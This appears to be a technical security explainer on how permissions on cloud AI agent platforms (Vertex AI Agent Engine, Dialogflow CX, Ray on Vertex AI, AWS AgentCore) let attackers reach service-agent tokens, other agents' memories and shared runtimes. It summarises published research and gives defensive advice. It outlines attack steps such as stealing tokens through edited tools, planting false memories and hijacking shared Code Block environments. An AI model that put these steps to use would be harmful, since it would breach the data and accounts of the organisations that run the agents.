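No single project's policy shows the whole path. The policy of finance-archive lists the service agent and its role but not the agents that run under it, and the policy of finance-agents doesn't show what the service agent may do in other projects. A reviewer can connect the two through the service agent's address, which contains the number of its home project. If that number is unfamiliar, it is worth finding the project and checking which agents run there.

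Veza, which sells access-mapping software, models an agent's access as links from the agent to its service account, then to the account's role grants on projects, folders or individual resources, and finally to the data the account can use.

#### Grants on a folder

An administrator who expects the assistant to need access to several finance projects might grant its role once on the folder that contains them. If the folder holds twelve projects, the assistant's identity can then read the buckets in all twelve. It can also read the buckets in any project that someone later creates in the folder or moves there, even if that person never looks at the folder's policy.

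The narrowest grant for the invoice assistant would cover only the bucket that holds the older invoices. Granting access one bucket at a time takes more work when an agent needs many buckets, but each grant then records a decision about particular data.

#### Service accounts and images from other projects

Moving an agent to a custom service account can itself create a cross-project path. Some companies keep their service accounts in one project and use them in others. An organisation policy can forbid this cross-project use, and Google Cloud tells customers who want it to make sure the policy isn't enforced in the project that holds the account.

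The administrator then gives the Vertex AI service agent from the agent's project the Service Account Token Creator role in the account's project. This role lets its holder obtain tokens for a service account. If the administrator grants it on the whole project, it covers every service account there, which could be most of the company's automated identities if the project exists to hold service accounts. Granting the role only on the account that the agent uses avoids this. In the Gemini CLI case, a similar permission to impersonate other accounts let an attacker who started with one service account gain the Editor role on an entire project.

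Customers who build their own container image for Agent Engine must also give an account in Google's tenant project the Artifact Registry Reader role so that it can read the image. A company whose policy forbids grants to outside organisations must first make an exception for Google. The command in Google's instructions grants the role on the customer's whole project, which covers every repository in it. If the account needs only the image, the customer can grant the role on that image's repository instead.

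Some access doesn't appear in an IAM policy. When a BigQuery table draws its data from a Google Sheets file, Google Cloud tells the customer to share the file with the service agent, as they would with a colleague. A reviewer would find that access in the file's sharing settings.

### From one agent to the project in Dialogflow CX

An attacker can sometimes use an agent's service agent token without running code beside the agent. Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service agents, could attach the token to a request that a developer had configured.

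Dialogflow agents use webhooks to contact other services. A shop's agent might send an order number to a web address and receive the delivery date. The developer chooses the address and how to authenticate the request. Google Cloud's reference for the Dialogflow API describes two kinds of token that can represent the service agent. An ID token, the default, proves the service agent's identity to Cloud Functions and Cloud Run, two services that run customers' code. An access token works with other Google Cloud APIs.

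NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Google's description of the flaw. A developer who could edit webhooks could configure one to authenticate with the service agent's access token. The developer had rights over an agent, but the service agent had rights across the project, so the developer could use its token to manage resources in other services associated with the project.

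This is another confused deputy problem. The service agent was allowed to make the requests, and the developer was allowed to edit the webhook, but nobody had given the developer the service agent's permissions. A company could have reviewed the developer's own roles and found none that applied to the whole project.

Google rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10, which is high severity. The flaw's description lists unexpected costs and resource depletion for the "producer project" as the consequences. In Google's usual terminology, that would be Google's own project, but the entry doesn't explain further. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 10 December 2025, the day Google published the CVE record. The assessment lists no known exploitation.

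Google fixed the flaw on its servers in February 2025 and says that customers don't need to do anything. The CVE record links to only one Google notice, a 12 June 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*. In it, Google announces that webhooks and tools can no longer authenticate with the service agent's access tokens, and that most customers can use service accounts instead. The entry doesn't mention a vulnerability.

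A customer reading the release notes in June would have learned that a feature had ended, but not that it had given webhook editors rights over the project. The CVE record came ten months after the fix. Companies that let contractors or other outsiders edit webhooks before February 2025 may want to check what the service agent did in that period, if they still have the logs.

The problem continued after the use of access tokens ended, because ID tokens remained. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes a flaw that the company reported to Google two days before the June notice. A user who could edit an agent's tools could get a tool to call Cloud Functions and Cloud Run with the service agent's identity, even if the user had no permission to call them. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 11 October 2025. The advisory's text calls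 the flaw critical, but its risk rating is low. As described, the flaw affected only those two services, so its reach was narrower than the webhook flaw's.

Google closed another route from an agent to its project on 15 March 2026. According to the release notes, Dialogflow had not properly checked permissions when a user imported a playbook, which contains instructions for an agent. A user with certain roles could have gained more privileges through a malicious import and potentially taken over the project. Google again said that customers didn't need to act.

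Since 23 October 2025, developers have been able to set up webhooks and tools to authenticate with a service account. The customer then decides what each one can access. If a team chooses an account with the Editor role on the project because that is the quickest way to get an old webhook working, the webhook will again have project-wide rights.

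## When permission to edit or run an agent gives its privileges

The Dialogflow developers gained rights across a project because they could edit one part of an agent. The same can happen on any platform where agents run under their own identities. A person can use an agent's permissions if they can change its code, open a shell (a command line) on the machine where it runs, or choose the role for a new agent.

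Suppose the company lets a contractor update the invoice assistant but gives them no access to storage. The contractor adds a function that copies files from the payroll bucket. The function runs as the assistant, which has permission to read that bucket, so the contractor gets the files. Google Cloud states the general rule in its IAM documentation: a long-running resource, such as a training job, acts with the permissions of its own identity, not those of the person who created it. An administrator who lets someone edit an agent therefore has to consider everything the agent's identity can do.

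### Updating an agent on Agent Engine

In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber described two cases of this in Vertex AI. For the first, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, started with a user who held the permission aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update. This permission lets its holder change an agent that is already running on Agent Engine. The attack took three steps:

1. The user replaced the agent with a version in which one tool, a currency converter, also contained the user's own code.
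2. Someone called the tool. This could be the attacker or an ordinary user of the agent.
3. The code fetched the default service agent's token from the metadata service, as Unit 42's test agent did in the study published two months later.

Storage permissions did not stop the researchers. Google's tools upload the packaged agent to a staging bucket, and the researchers could use a public bucket from an unrelated account for this.

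The token gave the user these rights in the project:

| Area | What the service agent could do |
|---|---|
| Chat sessions | List, read and update sessions, and add events to them |
| Memories, which an agent keeps between conversations | Create, read, change and delete them |
| Storage | List buckets and read every file, with the same four permissions that Unit 42 found |
| Logs and metrics | Write new entries |

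The permissions cover writing as well as reading chats, memories and files, though Shparaga and Hasson stress the reading. Someone who can change memories could plant a false one, for example that a supplier has a new bank account, and the agent might rely on it in a later conversation. The researchers don't report trying this.

How much an attacker gains depends on the permissions they already had. One of Google's predefined roles, aiplatform.expressAdmin, includes the update permission and full access to sessions and memories, but no storage permissions. An attacker with that role would gain access to the project's buckets, while one with a custom role that contains little besides the update permission would also gain access to the conversations. Google offers separate roles for viewing sessions and viewing memories, so an administrator could reasonably think that withholding those roles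 keeps the conversations private.

XM Cyber advises customers to restrict the update permission tightly. This is necessary but may not be enough where an automated system deploys the agents, because a developer who can change the source code doesn't need the permission. The system deploys the change for them. In such a setup, having a second person review each change guards against unauthorized updates, as restricting the permission otherwise would.

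### A root shell for Viewers

XM Cyber's second case involves Ray, an open-source library that spreads a program's work across many machines. Google runs Ray clusters for customers as Ray on Vertex AI. Teams use them mostly for machine learning, but a cluster in the same project as an agent can expose the agent's data.

By default, Google attaches an account called the Custom Code Service Agent to the cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others. The researchers found that a user with only two permissions, aiplatform.persistentResources.get and aiplatform.persistentResources.list, could open a shell on the head node from a link in the Google Cloud console. The shell had root privileges, which give full control of the machine. The user could then fetch the service agent's token and use it to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data, although the token's OAuth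 scopes blocked some of what the service agent's role allowed.

Both permissions belong to the Vertex AI Viewer role, which companies give to people who should see resources but not change them. Google's documentation page *Get persistent resource information* lists the two as the permissions needed to look up a persistent resource, such as a Ray cluster, so an administrator reading that description would have no reason to expect them to give a root shell.

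XM Cyber recommends checking who holds the Viewer role and limiting the two permissions to people who need access to the machines, which means giving everyone else a custom role without those permissions in place of the Viewer role. Customers can also reduce the privileges available through the shell by setting a custom service account for all of a cluster's nodes when they create it. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, customers should recreate their clusters at least every 30 days to get the latest infrastructure, which is a convenient time to change the account.

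### The same account in 2024

The Custom Code Service Agent had already featured in Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, which described two vulnerabilities in Vertex AI.

The first concerned custom jobs, which are programs that customers run on Vertex AI to train or adjust a model. A user with only the aiplatform.customJobs.create permission could submit any code, and it ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. With that identity, the researchers could list the project's service accounts, read and write all its buckets, and access all its BigQuery tables. They also downloaded images from Google's internal repositories, and did so again from Agent Engine in 2026.

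In the second case, an attacker with no account in the customer's project could publish a poisoned model in a public repository and wait for somebody to deploy it. When Unit 42 deployed such a model in its own test project, the model's container ran under an account that could read the other models deployed there. The researchers copied all of them, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter holds the additional weights from a customer's training, so it may be the most valuable part of the model.

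Unit 42 reports that Google fixed "these specific issues" but doesn't explain how. The fixes evidently left the first permission, aiplatform.customJobs.create, powerful. In July 2026, Google Cloud still described it as "highly privileged" and warned that it effectively gives editor-level access to other services in the project, such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery. Customers should grant it as carefully as they would grant that access. Administrators could easily miss the warning because it is in the description of the service agent's role, which they have little reason to read when giving the permission to a person.

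### Four kinds of AgentCore resource

BeyondTrust has mapped the ways a user of AWS's AgentCore can obtain an execution role's credentials. Four types of resource can have such a role, and all four run in microVMs where the metadata service provides the role's credentials.

| Resource | What it does | Permissions that let someone use an existing one to get its role | Must it have a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
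| Runtime | Hosts an agent's code | InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand | Yes |
| Harness | Runs an agent that AWS assembles from a chosen model and tools | InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand | Yes |
| Code Interpreter | Runs code that a caller submits | StartCodeInterpreterSession and InvokeCodeInterpreter | No |
| Custom Browser | Lets software control a web browser | StartBrowserSession and ConnectBrowserAutomationStream | No |

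The permission in the first two rows is the most powerful because it alone is enough to run shell commands as root in the microVM. The commands run beside the agent and never reach the model, so neither the model's instructions nor the filters on its input and output can stop them.

AWS added shell command execution to AgentCore Runtime in March 2026 for ordinary development work. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports shell command execution* (AWS, 2026) explains that agents often need to run tests, install packages or use version control, and that developers previously had to build their own way to do this. The commands share the agent's container, files and environment, which makes the feature useful for debugging but also exposes the agent's role.

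Commands work only if the runtime checks its callers through IAM. According to BeyondTrust, runtimes set up to accept JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed identity tokens, reject calls to run commands. AWS says that agents created after 17 March 2026 support commands automatically and that customers must redeploy older agents first. A team that redeploys an old agent for an unrelated reason therefore also turns the feature on.

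Many people may hold the permission without anyone having deliberately granted it. BeyondTrust notes that it comes with AWS's ready-made BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess policy and with any policy that uses a wildcard to allow all AgentCore actions. A wildcard also covers actions that AWS adds later, so if a company wrote such a policy in 2025, its developers gained the right to run commands in March 2026 without anyone editing it. A narrower wildcard for all actions whose names begin with "InvokeAgentRuntime" has the same effect. BeyondTrust recommends denying the permission across the whole organisation, except for an approved list of roles.

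### Choosing a role for a new agent

Someone who uses an existing agent gets only the role that the agent already has. They also need the agent's identifier, which they can look up if they have permission to list agents. BeyondTrust's other route is to create a new resource and choose its role. This takes more permissions, but it works in an account with no agents, and it can give access to a powerful role that no existing agent uses.

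The main control on this second route is the iam:PassRole permission. A person who sets up an AWS service to act on their behalf names a role for the service to assume later. The service first checks that the person has iam:PassRole for that role. AWS illustrates the danger with a user called Alice, who isn't allowed to do anything in S3. If Alice can pass a service a role that has S3 permissions, the service can work in S3 for her.

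The role's trust policy must also allow the service to assume it. An attacker who wants to use AgentCore therefore needs a role that AgentCore can assume and that the attacker has permission to pass to it. If the only such roles belong to agents with few privileges, the attacker gains little by creating another agent. The risk is greater if an administrator has added AgentCore to the trust policy of a broadly privileged role that other systems also use.

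Administrators can restrict iam:PassRole to named roles and add a condition that limits which service may receive them. AWS warns against using role tags to control the permission, because the results are unreliable. It also advises against granting the permission on all roles, which could let someone pass any role in the account. AWS says users should not be able to pass roles with more permissions than they have themselves, unless they are already administrators. BeyondTrust believes that most accidental escalation paths come from iam:PassRole grants broader than the deployment needs, though it gives no figures.

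Restricting iam:PassRole doesn't protect the roles of agents that already exist. AWS checks that permission when somebody gives a role to a resource, not when somebody runs commands in an agent that already has one. A review that covers only iam:PassRole would therefore miss everyone who holds InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand.

Google's nearest equivalent is iam.serviceAccounts.actAs, which a person needs to attach a custom service account to a training job. But Google Cloud says that users with certain permissions on the platform can create resources that use its default service agents. This is why one permission was enough in both ModeLeak and XM Cyber's first case. The researchers didn't need separate permission to use the service agent.

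A custom service account can therefore both narrow an agent's access and let the company decide who may deploy under that account. Before relying on this, a team should test whether Google makes the same check when someone updates an agent that already has a custom account. If Google checks only at the first deployment, anyone with the update permission could still take over the account.

### Intended behaviour or a flaw?

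XM Cyber reported both findings to Google. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

There are good arguments for Google's view. Cloud machines have run code under attached roles for years, as BeyondTrust and Sonrai Security both acknowledge while criticising AgentCore. An agent needs its own identity to work overnight or to answer questions from people who can't open the underlying files. If it used the permissions of whoever last edited it, it might stop working when that person changed jobs. And permission to update a program would be of little use if it didn't include changing the program's code.

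The researchers complain that administrators can't tell from a permission's name, or from the word "Viewer", how much access they are granting. Google's answer addresses this better in one of XM Cyber's two cases than in the other.

The name of the Agent Engine permission suggests that its holder can change an agent, but not that the holder can read every bucket in the project and every conversation with its agents. The default role gives that access, and the need to run code under some identity doesn't justify giving that identity so much. Google has also been inconsistent. When Dialogflow users could obtain a service agent's rights by editing a webhook, Google treated this as a high-severity vulnerability and removed the feature. Google may have classified the two differently because a webhook editor only configures a request, whereas someone who updates an agent supplies code and can expect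 it to run. But an administrator who had granted either permission would have been equally surprised by the access it gave.

Google's defence is much weaker in the Ray case, because Google applies stricter rules to a very similar feature, which lets customers open a shell on a machine running a training job. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, users need permission to create, view and cancel such jobs, and whoever started the job must have enabled the shell. If the job has a custom service account, users also need permission to act as that account. When Google Cloud introduced the shell, it presented the ability to run commands with the training code's credentials as a benefit.

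Those rules make sense because a person who can create training jobs can already run code under the default account, so the shell gives them no new power. A Viewer cannot create these jobs, but the Ray shell gives them root access to a machine that runs under the same account by default. Google warns that creating jobs amounts to editor-level access through that account, yet it also let Viewers, whose role is read-only, use the account.

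Google's instructions for Ray support the same conclusion, since they limit access through a cluster's public endpoint to people with at least the platform's User role. The researchers got in through the console link instead, so their finding doesn't strictly contradict the instructions. But it is hard to see why a root shell should require less permission than ordinary use of the cluster. Of the cases described here, this is the one Google should most clearly treat as a flaw.

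The argument about permission names is weaker for AWS, because "InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand" describes fairly well what the permission does. According to BeyondTrust, AWS also recommends withholding it from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly. But an administrator who uses a wildcard or a ready-made policy can grant the permission without seeing its name.

AWS advises that an agent's role, like a code interpreter's, should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke it. Taken literally, this would rule out many useful agents, including the invoice assistant, which helps employees because they can't access the invoice bucket themselves. A company can apply the rule strictly to everyone who can run commands in the agent or change its code, and give other employees only the separate AWS permission to ask it questions. The assistant could still become a confused deputy for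 those employees, so its role should stay narrow.

### What the providers have changed

In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Develop an application on the Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still listed the default service agent as a supported choice for Ray. It is the only choice for interactive sessions with Ray's client software if the cluster connects to the customer's private network through VPC peering, because those sessions don't work with a custom service account. Those customers can either submit their work as jobs, which do work with a custom account, or keep the default account and strictly limit who can open the shell.

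It is unclear from these pages whether a Viewer can still open the shell. XM Cyber's article reports no fix. A customer with a Ray cluster can check by creating a test user with only the Vertex AI Viewer role and looking for the shell link on the cluster's page in the console.

AWS's new command feature widened what a caller with the right permission can do to an agent, but AWS has also given customers a better way to control who may call one. Sonrai Security had complained that AgentCore didn't support resource policies, which list in one place who may use a particular resource. Customers could set central limits only through organisation-wide policies, which most developers can't edit. In December 2025, Kamino reported in *I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* that AWS had added resource policies for Runtime and for Gateway, another AgentCore service. AWS has since shown how to use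 one to let named roles from another company's account invoke an agent.

Sonrai's complaint was about Code Interpreter, so customers who use custom interpreters should check whether AWS supports resource policies for them too. Even if a resource policy lists the permitted callers, a developer in the same account may still have access if their own policy has a broad wildcard. To prevent this, the resource policy has to explicitly deny everyone who isn't on the list.

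AWS has also changed how some agents get their roles. AWS says that if a customer's account has the role manager feature switched on, AgentCore attaches a role automatically, and the developer chooses one only after selecting "Customize". This could make hurried developers less likely to pick an overly powerful role from a list, but it doesn't stop customers from adding permissions to a role later. BeyondTrust found that customers often do this with the default roles that AWS creates in its console, and anyone who can run commands in the agent can then use the added permissions.

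## How one compromised agent can reach others

An intruder who takes over one agent can sometimes reach the company's other agents, either because the first agent's role also covers their resources or because the agents run in the same environment. The company can narrow an overly broad role. But narrow roles may not keep agents apart if they share an environment, because code from one agent can interfere with the others directly.

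### Roles that cover a whole account

The AgentCore starter toolkit, AWS's older command-line tool for deploying agents, creates a runtime, a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image and an execution role. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that these execution roles gave each agent access to the images, memories and code interpreters of every other AgentCore agent in the account, a problem it named "Agent God Mode".

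These agents don't share an identity, as agents on Agent Engine do by default. According to AWS, the toolkit creates a separate role for each agent and derives part of the role's name from the agent's. But the roles all contain the same wildcards. A wildcard is an asterisk that stands for any name, so a grant on "repository/*" covers every image repository, including any that someone creates later. Unit 42 found wildcards in four grants:

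| What the role can use | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Any image repository | Download the code and files of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Any agent memory | Read or change what other agents remember |
| Any code interpreter | Run code with that interpreter's permissions |
| Any agent runtime | Send prompts to other agents |

The sample policy in the toolkit's documentation includes only the first of these four grants, so a reviewer should open the role itself in IAM.

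Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent. Its researchers downloaded another agent's image and found that agent's memory identifier in it. They inferred access to interpreters and other agents' runtimes from what the policy permits. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reports carrying out all four kinds of access between two test agents. The whole run took about four minutes, including less than one minute for the attack itself. Torkura works for Mitigant, which sells such simulated attacks.

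#### From an image to a memory

An agent's memory store holds its past conversations and the facts it has saved about users. The generated role lets an agent use any memory store in the account, but each request must include the store's identifier. In Unit 42's test, the identifier combined the agent's name with ten letters. If those letters are random, there are more than 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, so an attacker can't realistically guess one.

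The attacker doesn't have to guess, because the identifier was in a file inside the other agent's container image. The attack therefore takes three steps:

1. Use the grant on image repositories to download the other agent's image.
2. Find the memory identifier among its configuration files.
3. Use the grant on memories to read the agent's conversations or add false ones.

The identifier gave little protection because AWS doesn't treat it as a credential. It doesn't expire, it appears in ordinary configuration, and anyone with permission to list the account's memories can look it up. Torkura recommends keeping it out of the image and passing it to the agent at startup. It is also sensible, and more important, to limit the role to the agent's own memory, because the role then can't access another agent's memory even with the identifier.

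In Torkura's test, a single request returned the other agent's conversation history, including API credentials and identity-verification data. Mitigant had set up that agent for the test, so the result doesn't show what companies' real memories contain. The attacking agent then added a false event containing an instruction to the memory. AgentCore condenses events into long-term records, so the instruction persisted into later sessions. After such an attack, a company would have to clean the memory as well as fix the role.

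#### Borrowing an interpreter's role

Because code in an interpreter runs under the interpreter's own role, being able to call one extends what an agent can do:

*An agent's reach = its own permissions ∪ the permissions of every interpreter it may call*

The sign ∪ stands for union, so the agent can do anything that it or any of the interpreters is allowed to do. Suppose a delivery-support agent can't read any financial data, but the finance team has an interpreter whose role can read the payroll bucket. The wildcard lets the support agent start a session in that interpreter. Whoever controls the support agent can then run code there that reads the payroll files.

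As Torkura notes, this works only if some interpreter in the account has permissions that the agent lacks. If the interpreters have no roles, the attacker gains no new permissions.

The wildcard also makes it hard to follow AWS's rule that an interpreter have no more privileges than its callers. If every agent can call every interpreter, the rule limits each interpreter to the permissions that all the agents share. The finance interpreter would then lose its access to payroll, which it needs to do its job. If only the finance agent can call it, the interpreter can keep that access without breaking the rule.

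Sending a prompt to another agent gives an attacker less direct control, because the other agent's model and code determine how it responds. But that agent acts under its own role, so it can become a confused deputy. For example, an administrative agent might reset a password at the support agent's request. The risk is greater if the administrative agent's developers assumed that only trusted employees would send it requests.

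### AWS's response

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December, and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. In a statement to Unit 42, AWS said that the generated roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 doesn't report that AWS reduced the roles' permissions.

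The toolkit grants broad permissions by default. These are convenient in a prototype and do little harm in an account that contains nothing else, but a prototype can go into daily use without anyone replacing its role with a narrower one.

AWS's distinction between development and production also leaves a gap, because the wildcards in generated roles cover the whole account. A test agent with one of these roles can reach production agents in the same account, even if their own roles are narrow. Companies that keep using generated roles for testing should do so in a separate account.

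### Counting the paths between agents

Counting directed paths between agents shows the scale of the problem. There is a path from agent A to agent B if A's role gives it access to B. If all *n* agents in an account have the generated role, each can reach the other *n* − 1, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) paths. With 20 agents, there are 380 paths, and adding one more agent creates another 40, 20 in each direction.

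If only *k* of the *n* agents have the generated role, there are *k*(*n* − 1) paths:

| Agents in the account | Agents with the generated role | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 |
| 20 | 10 | 190 |
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

A company that fixes 19 of its 20 agents has removed 95% of the paths between them, but an intruder in the remaining agent can still reach all the others. The company should therefore start with the most exposed agents, such as those that read email from strangers.

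The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much an intruder would gain, and some paths lead to agents with nothing worth taking.

#### Granting access to named resources

Replacing each wildcard with the name of a resource removes the paths:

| Permission | What to grant |
|---|---|
| Download images | The agent's own repository |
| Use memory | The agent's own memory |
| Call interpreters | The interpreter the agent needs, if any |
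| Call other agents | Only the agents that the task requires |

An agent that AWS deploys from a zip file of code may not need access to images, because the role given for such agents in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* doesn't include it. AWS also lets customers restrict memory permissions so that an agent can write events only for a particular session or actor (usually a user).

If the invoice assistant has to call an agent that converts currencies, and no other agent needs such access, the 380 paths shrink to one. A reviewer should still follow chains of grants, because if the currency agent can call a treasury agent, an intruder in the invoice assistant may be able to reach the treasury agent in two steps.

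Granting each agent access to specific, named resources separates the agents only if they don't share those resources. If two agents use the same memory, an intruder in one can plant false information there for the other, even if each role names that memory exactly.

Somebody may also add a wildcard back later to get a failing agent working. To guard against this, AWS recommends setting a permissions boundary on every agent role. For example, a simple boundary shared by all agents could block all but one harmless interpreter.

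Companies can't rely on their logs to reveal such an attack. Torkura found that CloudTrail's default settings don't record interpreter use, agents' reading or writing of memories, or their calls to other agents. Customers have to turn on "data events" for the resources involved to record these actions. Even then, CloudTrail hides the content of a new memory event, so an investigator can see that one agent wrote to another's memory but has to open the memory to see what it wrote.

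### Does the newer tool create narrower roles?

AWS's guidance doesn't settle whether the AgentCore CLI, the starter toolkit's successor, creates narrower roles.

In its security advice for AgentCore Runtime, AWS tells customers not to use policies created by the CLI in production, which suggests that those policies are still broad. However, the wording closely resembles the warning that AWS added for the toolkit after Unit 42's report, so AWS may have carried it over without checking it against the new CLI's roles.

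As of early December 2026, the permissions page has a different warning, about the permissions of the person or system that runs the CLI, not those of the deployed agent. The page's sample execution role for agents that run from container images still has the wildcard on images, but it grants no access to memories, interpreters or other agents. It would therefore block three of the four kinds of access that Unit 42 described. However, the role is a sample for customers to adapt, and the CLI may generate a different one.

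AWS's *agents-harden*, a checklist for preparing CLI projects for production, provides more direct evidence. It says that the automatically created role can use every foundation model on Bedrock. It also advises limiting image access to the agent's own repository, which suggests that the default may be wider. The checklist doesn't mention wildcard grants on memories, interpreters or other agents. This may mean the role lacks them, but the evidence is weak because the toolkit's documentation didn't list those grants either.

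The CLI does handle memory identifiers better. It passes the identifier to the agent as an environment variable, so developers don't have to write it into the code (Jinno, 2026, *I tried deploying an AI agent to AgentCore using AgentCore CLI*). However, the CLI defines memories for a whole project, so developers should check that two agents in the same project don't accidentally share one.

Customers can check this for their own agents by deploying one with the CLI and looking for the four wildcards in its role. The project also includes the code that defines its cloud resources, which a developer can edit to narrow the role. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Construct Library* includes an example of such code that lets an agent use only one named model.

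Importing an existing agent into the CLI leaves its old execution role unchanged. A team could therefore stop using the toolkit entirely and still have the toolkit's wildcards in production.

### A shared environment in Dialogflow CX

*Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis on 7 July 2026, describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX that let someone with permission to edit one agent take control of others in the same Google Cloud project. A customer could have been exposed even with every permission set correctly.

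Developers can add Python to a Dialogflow agent through Code Blocks in its playbooks, for example to check that an order number is valid. All the agents in a project ran their Code Blocks in the same Cloud Run environment, which Google managed and the customer could not inspect.

The attacker needed only the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission, which an administrator can grant for a single agent. But anyone with that permission can add a Code Block, and Varonis found no restrictions on what its code could do. The code could overwrite the program that ran every agent's Code Blocks, and the attacker's version then handled the other agents' conversations too.

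The altered program could read each conversation in full and send it to the attacker. It could also reply as the agent. In Varonis's example, the agent asks the user to log in again, and the attacker collects the password. The user would have little reason to suspect the request, because it appears in the company's own chat window.

The administrator's limit on the permission worked as intended, since the attacker never edited another agent's playbook. But it didn't protect the other agents, because they weren't isolated from the compromised one once their code was running.

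Twenty agents in one shared environment again have 380 paths between them, whatever their roles allow. The agents shared an environment only within a project, so dividing them among four projects of five would have left 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 paths.

Varonis also found that the environment had unrestricted internet access, even when the customer had set up VPC Service Controls, Google's feature for keeping data inside a chosen perimeter. The environment sat outside that perimeter, so an attacker could use it to send data out. Code running in the environment could also get a token for a Google-managed service account from the metadata service, but that account had few privileges.

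#### The fix and the evidence of misuse

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully fixed it in June. The Hacker News reports that the flaw never received a CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known vulnerabilities. A security team that relies on CVE lists could therefore have missed it.

Neither Varonis nor Google knows of any attack that used the flaw. Widespread abuse is unlikely because an attacker had to be an insider or take over a developer's account, and the project had to contain agents with Code Blocks. But a customer can't rule out an attack from its own logs alone, because Google's logging service didn't record the change to the shared program. An attacker could also restore the original Code Block afterwards so that the console looked normal.

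Dialogflow's audit logs for data writes record edits to the playbook, if the company had them switched on. Varonis recommends checking these logs for unexpected edits, especially by people who rarely use the API or from unusual addresses. Error messages from failed requests may also reveal a malicious Code Block.

Varonis says that Google has repaired all the affected components, but it does not say whether agents in a project still share an environment. Companies can isolate a public chatbot from an agent that handles medical or payment data by putting them in separate projects, which also separates many of their permissions.

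### Agents on the same AWS machine

AWS's AgentCore normally runs each session in its own microVM, but customers can choose its Instances option, which uses ordinary virtual machines in their own account. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, several agents can run on one such machine and share its files. Putting the agents in separate containers doesn't create a security boundary between them.

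Each agent on the machine receives credentials for its own execution role, but any code on the machine can read every agent's credentials. Suppose the invoice assistant shares a machine with an agent that researches suppliers on the web. The research agent's role gives it no access to invoices. If a malicious web page leads it to run hostile code, that code can take the assistant's credentials and read the invoices anyway. In effect, each agent has the combined permissions of every agent on the machine.

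AWS says that agents sharing a machine must trust one another. Each session has its own machine, and AWS tells customers to run agents that need different permissions in separate sessions. The invoice assistant and the research agent should therefore run in different sessions. AgentCore enforces this separation only for agents that customers have set to run with elevated privileges, which always get a session to themselves.

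The session ID matters for security because it determines which machine handles a request. The caller supplies the ID, and AgentCore checks its format but not whether it belongs to that caller. If a company's web application makes all its requests under one AWS identity and accepts session IDs from users' browsers, one user could enter another's session. The same mistake might let a user start the research agent on the machine where the invoice assistant is running. AWS advises companies to assign session IDs on their own servers, based on who has logged in, and to use separate AWS identities for different users or customers where security matters most.

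## What OAuth scopes add, and when they reach a workspace

The permissions described so far give access to storage, databases and other agents. Companies usually keep their email, calendars and documents in a separate service such as Google Workspace. Unit 42 took the token from its test agent on Agent Engine and found that the token's OAuth scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Google set these scopes by default, and customers couldn't edit them.

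The researchers don't report reading any Workspace data. The scopes alone would not have allowed it, because the token's account must also have access to the data.

### Broad scopes on Agent Engine, narrower ones on Ray

The scopes that Unit 42 found also covered Google Analytics and YouTube. The default scopes for a new virtual machine on Google Cloud are far narrower. They cover reading from storage, writing logs, metrics and traces, and some service-management features.

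The broad scope that Google Cloud recommends for virtual machines covers Google Cloud services, so that advice doesn't explain why an agent's token should cover Gmail or YouTube. Unit 42 gives no reason either. Google may have wanted agents to open documents that customers share with them, without making each customer configure scopes first.

On Ray, the scopes were narrower than the role. The Custom Code Service Agent's role included permission to obtain access tokens for service accounts and to sign data with their keys, either of which can let a program act as another account. Shparaga and Hasson found that their token's scopes blocked IAM operations, so they could use neither permission, but they could still access storage, logs and BigQuery.

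Without that block, a person with only the Viewer role might have used the cluster's account to reach other service accounts in the project. But the block did not protect the company's files. Different scopes could have protected them only by cutting the cluster off from storage or making its access read-only. Google Cloud describes scopes as coarse-grained, and no scope can limit a token to one bucket. The company would have to change the account's roles to keep the cluster out of the payroll bucket while preserving its access to the training data.

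### One bucket and one Drive folder

Suppose the invoice assistant needs access to a storage bucket of invoices and a Drive folder where the finance team keeps supplier contracts. An IAM role grants permission for the bucket, and Drive's sharing settings grant it for the folder. The table shows what happens when the assistant uses its own token and no boundary or deny policy applies.

| Does the token have the scope? | Does the account have permission? | Storage bucket | Drive folder |
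|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant can read it. This is the default on Agent Engine. | The assistant can read it. This is the result if someone shares the folder with its account. |
| Yes | No | Refused, for example because a custom service account has no storage role. | Refused. This is the default on Agent Engine. |
| No | Yes | Refused, even if the role covers every bucket in the project. | Refused, even though someone has shared the folder. |
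| No | No | Refused | Refused |

Google documents the rule behind this table for virtual machines, not for Agent Engine. The Ray result is consistent with the rule, because the role allowed the IAM operations but the missing scope blocked them.

### Files and calendars shared with an agent

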